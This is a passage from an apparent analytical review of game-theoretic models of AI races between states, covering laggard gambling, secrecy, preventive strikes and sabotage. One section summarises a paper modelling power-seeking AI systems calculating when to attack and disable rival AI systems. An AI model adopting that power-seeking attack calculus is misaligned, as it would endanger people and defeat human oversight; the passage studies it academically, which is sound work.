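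Calling this laggard "capable" overstates its chances, since each of its attempts has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. It gambles anyway because a disaster is only 0.1 worse for it than losing, and it's very likely to lose if it waits. In this example, the model's assumptions keep its chance of success below 4% whatever the value of L. So the laggard's view that defeat is nearly as bad as disaster matters as much to the result as its chance of winning.

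*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, a laggard may race while the leader pauses, but the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are nearly equal. The conclusions differ because a smaller gap in this model changes only who is likely to win, and a state that races carries the same 15% risk whether it is ahead or behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up has also learned to use the technology more safely. Which model fits better depends on whether a state closes the gap by understanding the technology better or just by acquiring more computing power.

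There is some evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often.

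This support is fairly weak. The researchers looked for the effect only after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The effect applied to rounds after both players had chosen safety, and its statistical significance depended on whether the researchers accounted for each player's first choice. A rival's unsafe choice in the previous round was a better predictor. The setbacks also harmed only the player who took the risk, though that difference may not matter much for the laggard, since Stafford and colleagues found that their propositions still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

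In a variant of the model where even level 3 carries some risk, a race with a large gap is still the most dangerous kind when enmity and L are high. In a variant with three competitors, the safest race has one leader and two laggards when either enmity or L is low, and is a three-way tie when both are high. In between, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

Stafford and colleagues caution against using the model to argue that a third country should help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity may be more effective. This seems right, since lower enmity never increases the total risk in their model, while a laggard that gets help may pass through the most dangerous part of the race before it draws level.

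### What changes when the racers are states

Armstrong and colleagues used enmity to model development teams before it appeared in models of states. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies it to firms, which may prefer a rival's success to a disaster that damages the wider economy. Stafford and colleagues apply it to relations between countries. They suggest that Russia might cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Britain probably would not.

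A larger change is that states can wait, learn and respond to each other's progress. The leader may therefore deploy early to stop the laggard from deploying something worse. This motive is absent from *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team chooses its safety level once. The table shows the total risk for each combination of choices in the earlier example with e = 0.3, where the strongest versions have a 16% risk. These totals apply when both states keep to their choices while the gap lasts and use their strongest versions if they tie.

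| Leader's choice | Laggard waits | Laggard deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7% | 24% |
| Deploy the weaker version | 9% | 19% |
| Deploy the strongest version | 17% | 17% |

The leader's strongest version is its most dangerous choice if the laggard waits, but its safest if the laggard deploys, because that version usually ends the race before the laggard gets a turn. Even a leader that cared only about avoiding disaster would then rush. When a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the leader loses this reason to rush, although it still wants to win.

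A leader in this position can sincerely claim that it is deploying a dangerous technology for everyone's safety. The claim is correct only if the laggard would otherwise have gambled. If the laggard would have waited, the leader has raised the risk from 9% to 17%.

### Why gambling is not a preventive strike

The laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* cannot attack the leader's programme by bombing a data centre, stealing or corrupting research, or lowering the leader's knowledge level in any other way. Deployment may itself be aggressive, as in the paper's example of a state that uses a new cyberweapon against a rival's financial institutions, but this is a way of winning the race with a finished technology.

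Stafford and colleagues mention preventive attack only in a footnote, where they liken the pressure on both states to deploy early to the pressure to attack before a shift in power. International relations scholars trace the pressure to attack partly to commitment problems. In Fearon's model, a declining state fights because it expects worse terms later. The frustrated laggard likewise deploys because it expects the leader to master the technology and win. In both models, the decision can be rational even though it leaves the two sides collectively worse off.

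When e = 0.9, the laggard's expected payoff is −0.84 if it gambles and −0.88 if it always waits. The leader's is −0.51 if the laggard gambles and −0.09 if it waits. The laggard's restraint would therefore lower its own payoff by about 0.05 and raise the leader's by about 0.42, so any transfer between those amounts would leave both better off. This is a bargaining range like the one in the bargaining theory of war, but the states in the model have no way to make such a transfer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds one possible deal, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous technology.

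The parallel between gambling on unsafe technology and striking the leader fails because the two actions affect the leader differently. A successful strike delays or destroys the leader's programme, so it can help the laggard even if the laggard never builds the technology. A gamble helps only if it succeeds, or if the laggard thinks even a disaster is worth risking to avoid defeat. If the gamble fails harmlessly, the leader is as far ahead as before.

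War in Fearon's model also differs from a gamble because each side's cost is known and does not rise with technical ignorance. A gamble risks a shared disaster, and that risk is high because the laggard knows too little. A technically backward state could therefore be an effective attacker if it had strong armed forces or good saboteurs, even though it would be a poor gambler.

Power also shifts differently in the two models. In the bargaining model, a declining state becomes less able to win a war as its rival rises. In the race model, the laggard's technology does not get worse while it waits, and may improve, but the laggard risks losing the chance to use it because the race ends when the leader succeeds. A state that still had military power after losing the race could try to bargain over the result, but the race model ends there, with a payoff of −e for the loser.

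### The expense of staying in the race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that competing costs nothing and that states cannot speed up their research by spending more. Stafford and colleagues point out that adding these costs could produce a version of what they call "costly peace", the problem Powell described in which states must keep paying for deterrence indefinitely. In a technology race, a state might deploy a risky version of the technology to end the contest rather than keep paying to compete.

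They expect this to be rare. A country cannot easily turn factories and soldiers into researchers, so extra spending soon buys little progress. It can also seek security through other weapons or technologies. They found it hard to name a historical case in which research itself became unsustainably expensive, although building armoured warships and nuclear weapons did strain national budgets.

The first of these reasons is weaker for AI than for most research. Stafford and colleagues list powerful computer hardware among the factors that determine a state's AI abilities, and a state can buy hardware far more easily than it can train scientists. If progress depends heavily on computing, a race could absorb a large share of national resources, as arms production has in the past. How long a state would keep funding the race also depends on how far behind it believes it is. In this model, both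 states see each other's knowledge level at the start of every period, so neither has to guess.

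## Private information about a rival's capability

In practice, states usually have to guess how capable their rivals are. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied how this uncertainty affects the risk of an accident. They took the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, made the racers two states, and dropped the rule that the best performer always wins.

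### A race with room for luck

As before, a state's performance is its capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, minus its safety s. Its payoff is again 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster.

Luck now affects who wins. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance whatever the lead. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

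Economists use formulas of this kind to model contests between inventors. International relations scholars use them to model wars, where m stands for the advantage of attacking. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the formula only to determine who finishes first.

In an AI race, decisiveness depends on how well developers understand the route to the technology. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same paper, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argued that a race would be highly decisive if more computing power and known methods were enough to build the technology, and less decisive if somebody still had to find the right algorithm. The players in the draft were "firms or states". The later version limited them to states but kept essentially the same model.

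Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. The United States then raised its spending on the bomb to 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which was enough reason to hurry.

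### What each state knows

Suppose first that neither state knows any capability, even its own. As in the original model, both choose the same safety, at the level where the gain from a small cut equals the loss. But luck makes near-ties less likely, so a small cut decides fewer races. The chosen safety is s = 1/(2eq), capped at 1, where q measures how likely a near-tie is once luck counts. In the paper's main example, µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9. If the better performer always wins, q is 0.69 and safety is 0.80. At a decisiveness of 5, luck lowers q to 0.56 and raises safety to 0.99.

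If each state knows only its own capability, stronger states again take more care. A strong state expects to win, so it will probably bear the risk it takes. A weak state seldom wins, so its carelessness seldom hurts it, and it has more need of the performance gained by cutting safety. With unlimited decisiveness and e = 0.9, a state with capability 1.2 chooses a safety of 0.63 and one with capability 0.4 chooses 0.21. The danger comes from races where both states are weak, or where a weak one wins by luck.

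When capabilities are public, the gap between the states' capabilities matters instead. The table gives solutions to the paper's equilibrium conditions for a decisiveness of 5 and e = 0.9.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 56% | 50% | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 52% | 39% | 0.18 |
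| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 41% | 30% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 10% | 16% | 0.14 |

Two equal states that know they are equal cut safety sharply, because near a tie even a tiny cut, ε, raises the chance of winning by mε/4. The same comparison of gain and loss gives a safety of 2/(me), which is only 0.22 at a decisiveness of 10, so the chance of disaster is 78%. Both states would do far better with full safety, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. At a decisiveness of 5, full safety would be worth 0.55 to each of them instead of 0.24.

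A leader that knows its rival is far behind can choose full safety and still probably win. In the table, the laggard's safety falls as the gap grows, although Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a distant laggard also cuts fewer corners, since doing so is rational only for a state close enough to overtake. Each cut in safety raises the laggard's chance of winning by a larger proportion when that chance is small, and the laggard cannot leave the race. The race still gets safer as the gap grows because the leader is careful and usually wins.

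### When openness is safer

The overall chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities the two states might have. These figures again use µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9.

| Decisiveness | No capability known | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 49% | 49% |

More decisive races are generally more dangerous because states gain more by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved this for races in which states don't know even their own capability and for races in which each knows only its own. For public information, they proved only that risk is higher when decisiveness is unlimited than when it is near zero, and in their simulations risk dips slightly once decisiveness passes 20. They also proved that risk is never higher in the first case than in the second. But states can hardly choose not to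 know their own capability, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

Public information is safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous just above it. As decisiveness falls, the laggard wins more often by luck, which adds risk because the laggard is less careful. But states also gain less from cutting corners, so they do it less. This reduction is large with public information, because most of the danger comes from near-equals, whose gain from cutting corners shrinks in proportion to decisiveness. With private information, a weak state cannot tell whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak, so it keeps taking risks.

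In this example, though, openness makes little difference either way. It lowers the risk by five percentage points at a decisiveness of 4 and raises it by two at 7. The difference vanishes at unlimited decisiveness, so secrecy does not always help in a decisive race. The effect of openness also depends on µ, the range of capabilities. In the original model, openness could lower the risk when µ and enmity were both low, but raised it when µ was high. A wide range makes near-ties rare, but it makes races between two weak states even rarer, and those are the races in which private information is dangerous.

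*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports the general point about luck. In its model, a state prefers to pause under a wider range of conditions when there is more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

The risk is much higher if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version before the race ends. When no capabilities are known and decisiveness is 5, the chance of disaster is 1% if only the winner's safety counts and 46% if both states' safety counts equally. The risk rises because each state still loses just as much performance by being cautious but gets only part of the benefit.

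Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to two sources. States may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would threaten their security. Even bitter enemies would not take great risks to be first to build a slightly better fighter jet. A state that cares more about avoiding disaster, as the paper suggests democracies do, will take less risk, but it will also cut safety if its rival is careless.

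Both states choose their level of safety only once, so neither can reward the other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, an effect that such a model cannot include. When firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The longer the rival's reaction is delayed, the harder restraint is to sustain.

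### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four cases:

- The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, put up its own satellite less than four months later.
- South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond by racing.
- Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty and do not try to catch up.
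- In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry.

The missile case began partly with a bluff by Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved it was ahead. That seems doubtful, because the Soviet Union had no lead to prove, and in their own model a laggard that knows the gap still takes large risks.

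The cases also differ from the model in other ways. Most treaty members stay out of the race in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, but the model does not allow states to stay out. The missile race mainly produced larger arsenals, and the case provides little evidence about whether either side built less safe missiles. Khrushchev's boast also depended on lying about capability, which states in the model cannot do, although they may not know each other's capability.

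### Hiding strength and exaggerating it

The same equations give the payoff from lying about capability. At a decisiveness of 5 and e = 0.9, two equal states would each get 0.24 if both knew the truth. Suppose one state pretends to be behind by 1 and its rival believes it. The rival then chooses full safety, and the liar can choose a safety of 0.81 and still win 72% of the time. The liar's payoff rises to 0.61, and the chance of disaster falls from 56% to about 14%. The deceived state also does better, getting 0.34, because both states take fewer risks.

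If the liar instead pretends to be ahead by 1, the other state cuts its safety to 0.34. The liar gets only 0.19, and the chance of disaster rises to 64%. In this race a state does better by looking weak, and a boast like Khrushchev's backfires. Neither trick would work for long, because a rival that expected concealment would not relax.

Fearon observed that a state has a reason to exaggerate its strength when bargaining, since doing so may win concessions or deter future challenges. Looking strong could therefore help a state in a territorial dispute while making its technology race more dangerous. Khrushchev wanted the bargaining benefit, since Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would give way on foreign policy.

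In the war model, private information can lead to war by hiding which settlements both states would prefer to fighting. Suppose state A puts its chance of winning a war at 75%, while state B puts its own at 50%. If war would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize, A will accept no less than 0.65 of it and B no less than 0.4. These minimums add up to 1.05, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever their combined overconfidence, here 0.25, exceeds their combined cost of war, here 0.2.

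Fearon argued that fully rational states can disagree in this way only if each knows something the other does not. Pooling what they know would bring their estimates together and reveal a deal. But a state's claims about its strength are no more believable than its claims about the costs of war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it would fight. States may even fight to prove claims that others would not otherwise believe, as when a rising power wants others to recognise its strength.

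States also hide their strength for military reasons. Lindsey (2018) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that an uninformed opponent may choose the wrong strategy on the battlefield. Both strong and weak states can gain more from this mistake than they would win in negotiation by revealing how strong they are.

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, studied states that begin with no private information and invest in military capacity before they bargain. These states have reason to keep each other uncertain about how much they have built, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori use the result to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

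Revealing that two states are equally capable could make war less likely but an accident more likely. In the war model, states that know they are equally strong can still avoid war, because the width of the bargaining range does not depend on who would win. In the race model, states have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety when they know they are equally close to a dangerous technology.

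Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Meirowitz and Sartori as well as Fearon, but they set war aside to study accidents, over which they think states have far more control. This is a sensible way to isolate one danger, but when they call public information safer, they mean only that an accident is less likely.

### How openness could invite a strike

The last row of the table of capability gaps looks like the best case, because once both states know that the leader is ahead by 1, the leader chooses full safety and the chance of disaster is only 10%. But the laggard then also knows that it has a 16% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.14. A laggard that had hoped the race was level would have expected 0.24.

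Preventive war comes from a commitment problem rather than from ignorance, so information that lets the leader slow down may also persuade the laggard that it must act soon. If the laggard can attack, the capability gap that makes accidents least likely could also make war most likely. Rivals with nearly equal capability have the strongest reason to cut corners, but neither expects to lose, so each has less reason to risk an attack.

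Openness can also make an attack easier to carry out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that can arm in secret and a rival that wants proof that it is not. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather use what it learns to attack. No agreement is possible if reassuring the rival takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, the two states can always agree on enough monitoring, even when cheating is very tempting.

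Iraq had a strong reason to keep inspectors out even though it had little to hide about its weapons. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

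The same difficulty could arise in monitoring AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors checking the declarations might study each side's chips, networks and use of computing power, and could learn where the bottlenecks are and which sites support military work. A state planning sabotage would want much the same information. Better analysis makes cheating easier to catch, but it also lets a rival infer more from the same data.

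Daley also argues that openness depends on what states expect a lead to bring. If leads are likely to be temporary, both sides may value a warning of what the other is doing. If a lead could last, the laggard would still welcome the warning, but the leader would have no reason to give it. These expectations concern what a state gains by winning, so they are separate from decisiveness, which affects who wins the race.

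Ignorance about the technology itself may also prevent a strike. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief could make preventive war less likely, but it could also lead states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. A convincing public demonstration might make both states more careful about safety while giving the laggard its first good reason to attack.

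## Adding the option to strike to a race

Whether a laggard attacks also depends on what it can see the leader doing, as a small game illustrates. The game's numbers are invented and it comes from no published model, but its payoffs have the same form as those in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

The leader has mastered the technology and will win the race unless something stops it. The leader can race or hold back. The laggard can wait, gamble on a version of the technology it does not fully understand, or strike the leader's programme by sabotage, cyberattack or force. Winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −0.6, so enmity, e, is 0.6. A disaster is worth −1 to both states. If neither state gets the technology, the standoff is worth −0.2 to each because both go without its benefits.

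A gamble wins the race for the laggard 10% of the time, causes a disaster 11% of the time, and changes nothing the other 79% of the time. A strike on a racing leader restores the standoff half the time, and otherwise the leader goes on to win. Either way, the strike lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.1 and the leader's by 0.15. If the leader is holding back, a strike leaves the standoff in place and only lowers both payoffs by these amounts.

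The table shows the average payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Laggard waits | Laggard gambles | Laggard strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader races | 0, −0.6 | −0.17, −0.584 | −0.25, −0.5 |
| Leader holds back | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.328, −0.268 | −0.35, −0.3 |

When the leader races and the laggard gambles, the leader gets −0.6 in 10% of cases and −1 in 11%, for an average of −0.06 − 0.11 = −0.17. The laggard gets −1 in 11% of cases and −0.6 in 79%, for an average of −0.11 − 0.474 = −0.584. If the laggard strikes instead, the leader has equal chances of −0.2 and 0, minus its cost of 0.15, for an average of −0.25. The laggard has equal chances of −0.2 and −0.6, minus its cost of 0.1, for an average of −0.5.

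Suppose first that the laggard cannot strike, so only the first two columns apply. If the leader races, the laggard gambles, because −0.584 is slightly better than −0.6. The leader can foresee this but still races, because its payoff of −0.17 is 0.03 better than the −0.2 it would get from holding back. The result is an 11% chance of disaster. If the leader held back, there would be no such risk, because the laggard would wait rather than lower its own payoff from −0.2 to −0.268 by gambling.

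### When the laggard can see restraint

Suppose the laggard can also strike, and that it sees the leader's choice before making its own. If the leader races, the laggard's best reply is to strike, which gives the laggard a payoff of −0.5. The leader would then get −0.25, which is worse than the −0.2 it gets by holding back, so it holds back. The laggard's best reply to that is to wait. Nobody fights, and there is no risk of disaster. Compared with the game without strikes, the leader's payoff is 0.03 lower and the laggard's is 0.384 higher.

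This is deterrence, which requires the leader to expect a strike if it races and peace if it does not. The leader can expect peace here because attacking a restrained leader would lower the laggard's payoff from −0.2 to −0.3.

The game also assumes that the leader cannot reverse its choice. If the leader could resume racing after the laggard had stood down its saboteurs, seeing the programme idle once would not be enough, and the laggard would have to keep watching it and stay able to strike.

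### When it cannot

If every number stays the same but the laggard must choose without knowing what the leader has done, the leader does better by racing whatever the laggard chooses. The leader gets 0 from racing and −0.2 from holding back if the laggard waits, −0.17 and −0.328 if the laggard gambles, and −0.25 and −0.35 if the laggard strikes. The laggard can work this out, so it strikes. The leader ends up with −0.25 and the laggard with −0.5, although both would have preferred the standoff.

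The leader could announce that it was holding back, but a leader that was racing would announce the same thing. Unlike in Fearon's account of private information, each state knows the other's capability, costs and preferences exactly, but the laggard cannot see whether the leader is racing. The leader's promise to hold back fails because the leader would gain by secretly breaking it. This is a commitment problem that better observation would solve, unlike the one in the two-period bargaining example, where the states already knew everything and still fought.

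The same option, with identical costs and chance of success, therefore produces deterrence in one case and an attack in the other. Neither case ends in disaster, because a laggard that strikes does not gamble. When restraint is hidden, the attack leaves the two states with a combined payoff of −0.75, almost the same as the −0.754 they get when the laggard can only gamble. This comparison makes the strike look better than it should, because a strike in the game cannot grow into a larger war.

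Real observation would fall in between. Suppose the laggard sees the leader's choice with probability v and otherwise learns nothing. If it expects the leader to hold back, it waits when it learns nothing, so a leader that races gets −0.25 with probability v and 0 otherwise. Holding back is at least as good only if v is 80% or more. When v is below two-thirds, the leader always races and the laggard always strikes. When v is between two-thirds and 80%, both states act unpredictably in the only equilibrium, with the leader racing half the time and the laggard sometimes striking when it has learned nothing. Moderately good surveillance can therefore lead to an attack on a leader that was holding back, which never happens in equilibrium when surveillance is very good or very poor.

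How well competitors can observe one another also matters in races without attacks. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between firms. When the risk of disaster is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can monitor one another only imperfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing in the hope that another will quit first.

Openness about capability could provoke a strike, but openness about whether the leader is racing makes one less likely, because the leader can then avoid an attack by stopping. An inspection that revealed both could make an attack either more or less likely.

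### The general conditions

Let u be what each state loses in a standoff, r the chance that a strike restores the standoff, and a and b the costs of the strike to the laggard and the leader. Let w be the chance that a gamble wins and d the chance that it causes a disaster. If the laggard can see the leader's choice, the threat of a strike keeps the peace when four conditions hold:

- Striking a racing leader is better for the laggard than waiting: r(e − u) > a.
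- Striking is also better than gambling: r(e − u) − a > we − d(1 − e).
- The leader would rather hold back than race and suffer a strike: b > (1 − r)u.
- The laggard would rather leave a restrained leader alone than gamble: wu < d(1 − u).

The left side of the first condition is the chance that a strike works multiplied by what the laggard gains from a standoff instead of a defeat. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which exceeds the strike's cost of 0.1. The second condition compares the laggard's net gain from a strike, 0.1, with its net gain from a gamble, 0.016. In the third, 0.15 exceeds 0.1, and in the fourth, 0.02 is less than 0.088.

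If restraint is hidden, the leader races whenever a standoff is costly and a strike might fail. The damage b does not affect this decision, so a more destructive weapon would not deter the leader. This is because a laggard that strikes without knowing whether the leader has held back does the same damage either way.

The third condition fails if a strike costs the leader only 0.05. Racing then gives the leader −0.15 even after an attack, which is better than the −0.2 it gets in a standoff, so it races in full view and the laggard strikes. The laggard gets −0.5, which is 0.3 less than in a standoff, while the leader gains only 0.05 from racing. Both would be better off if the laggard paid the leader anything between 0.05 and 0.3 to hold back. The width of this bargaining range is a + b + (1 − r)(e − 2u). The first two terms are the costs of fighting, as in Fearon's model. The last term appears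 because the race itself can destroy value. A winner and a loser together lose 0.6, while two states in a standoff lose only 0.4. The states still fight because they have no way in the game to make the payment or to enforce an agreement that the leader hold back.

The second condition fails if a strike costs the laggard more than 0.184. The laggard then gambles instead, the leader races, and the 11% chance of disaster returns. The same happens at the original costs if a strike has less than a 29% chance of working. The leader would welcome either change, because its payoff would be −0.17 instead of −0.2. It therefore has a reason to harden its data centres or threaten retaliation, although deterring a strike brings back the gamble that endangers both states.

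Enmity changes the outcome as well. The table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Enmity e | No strike possible, restraint visible | Strike possible, restraint visible | Strike possible, restraint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Leader races, laggard waits | Leader races, laggard waits | Leader races, laggard waits |
| 0.4 to 0.52 | Leader races, laggard waits | Leader holds back | Leader races, laggard strikes |
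| 0.52 to 0.9 | Leader races, laggard gambles | Leader holds back | Leader races, laggard strikes |
| Above 0.9 | Leader holds back | Leader holds back | Leader races, laggard strikes |

In the second row, the laggard is too cautious to gamble but would still attack. If it could not strike, the leader would win safely, so the threat prevents a race that carried no risk of disaster. In the last row, losing to a gamble would be so bad for the leader that it holds back even if the laggard cannot strike. The threat of a strike makes the world safer only in the third row, and only if restraint is visible.

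### A model in which the leader attacks

Political scientists modelled races for new weapons before anyone modelled an AI race. One example is Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races*, published in *International Organization* in 1999. In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider attacks in a race for AI, but their players are AI systems rather than states. They ask whether the first AI system to seek power will permanently disable all the others or several will survive.

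The outcome depends on three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leader's system needs to plan and carry out an attack, defence time is how long the rival's system needs to prepare a defence, and lag is how far the rival is behind the leader. The leader's attack succeeds if attack time is less than lag plus defence time. For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. With a lag of 15 days, the rival's defence is ready on day 35, five days too late. With a lag of 5 days, it is ready on day 25 and the attack fails.

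The model assumes that both systems take the same time to become powerful enough to attack, so this time cancels out. The lag gives the leader an advantage even if attack and defence are equally fast. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow for uncertainty about the lag, the attack time and the defence time. With an average lag of 15, an average attack time of 30 and an average defence time of 3, the leader's attack has about a 0.3% chance of success under the spreads they assume. With averages of 60, 6 and 3, success is nearly certain.

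They then let the systems choose whether to attack, defend or pursue other goals. They argue that victory is worth far more to the leader than leaving its rival alone, since the rival may later interfere with its plans or overtake it. A failed attack is only slightly worse than peace unless other systems respond with sanctions or retaliation. As an invented example, suppose victory is worth 1, peace 0.2 and a failed attack 0.15. The leader should then attack if its chance of success is above about 6%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −0.5, that threshold rises to about 47%.

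The laggard seldom attacks in this model because it usually does better by defending. Its attack starts late, so it works only if the lag plus the attack time is less than the leader's defence time. The laggard also has no defence while it prepares an attack, and the leader may strike first.

In the worked game the laggard attacks, because a state that is behind in AI may still have missiles, spies and hackers. The AI systems in *The Polarity Problem* fight with the capabilities they are racing to develop, so a system that falls behind is also weaker in a fight. The paper's model could still be relevant to states if the leader used its new AI to attack first. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think their approach, which borrows heavily from cybersecurity, fits conventional war poorly. They would use other models for a conflict between AI systems and humanity.

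Ignorance also has opposite effects in the two models. A system that does not know whether it is leading has less reason to expect its own attack to succeed and more reason to expect an attack from its rival. Suppose an attack takes one month, a defence takes two, and the lag is six months. A system certain that it leads knows its attack will beat any defence. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that it leads, its attack has at most a 50% chance of beating a prepared defence, and there is a 50% chance that its rival can strike first. Both systems then have more reason to defend. More rivals strengthen this effect, because an attacker must defeat all of them.

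In *The Polarity Problem*, uncertainty about who is ahead discourages attack because it makes the attacker less confident of winning. This is compatible with the result of the worked game, where uncertainty about whether the leader is racing causes attack by removing the leader's reward for restraint. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that political scientists usually expect better information to prevent conflict, but point out that it does so by helping the parties find and keep a bargain, something their systems cannot do.

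They defend that assumption with Fearon's two explanations of war. Power-seeking systems would have secrets and reasons to lie about them. The laggard would gain nothing by making concessions, because the leader could accept them and then attack. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement. The argument about concessions is the more convincing of the two, since it describes the same commitment problem that arises when a state gains a decisive strategic advantage.

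Each system also chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, as in the hidden version of the worked game. If the laggard could see an attack coming before deciding whether to defend, the leader would have to account for the laggard's response. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this extension but do not solve it.

### Sabotage between states

Most recent race models still leave out attack, including some that refer to preemption. One of the four situations in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is called "Preemption", but it is a race that neither state will leave while the other continues. In Tan's model, preempting a rival means deploying first. Commercial models also omit attack. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, for example, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Patell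 and Guest let a state start a preventive conflict, but their game is about how the leader can reassure its rival and leaves out the race.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models a race between the United States and China in which each side can sabotage the other. The first version is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

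This is a bleaker result than deterrence, because sabotage continues even against a state that cooperates. The worked game gives a similar result if a strike can do more than restore a standoff. Suppose an attack on a restrained leader lets the laggard win the race with probability x. The attack is then worth −0.2(1 − x) − 0.1 to the laggard, which is better than waiting if x is above one half. In that case the laggard attacks whatever the leader does, so the leader gains nothing by holding back. Whether sabotage deters or only adds to the damage therefore depends on whether it can put the saboteur ahead.

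The finding about repeated play is more surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier by letting each side punish the other later for cheating. The reason may be that a breakthrough would end the repetition and leave the loser unable to punish the winner. Root does find that cooperation is possible in the last version of the model, where misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems create risks that build up for both countries.

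The best-known proposal to use sabotage as a deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is informal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe it as a system in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Fudenberg and Koh cite the proposal to outline how the threat of destroying data centres might sustain cooperation, but the firms in their own model can only speed up or slow down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime might arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. States could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or the supply of chips. They might do so because they fear a rival's power or fear that it will lose control of its AI.

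The second motive, fear of an accident, would change the worked game, where the leader's technology is always safe. Suppose instead that racing carries a 20% risk of disaster unless a strike stops it. If the laggard waits, its payoff from a race falls from −0.6 to −0.68. A strike that works half the time is then worth −0.54 to it, so the gain from striking rather than waiting rises from 0.1 to 0.14, which makes the threat to strike more believable. Even if the laggard did nothing, the leader would get −0.2 from racing, the same as from holding back, so it has less to give up by not racing.

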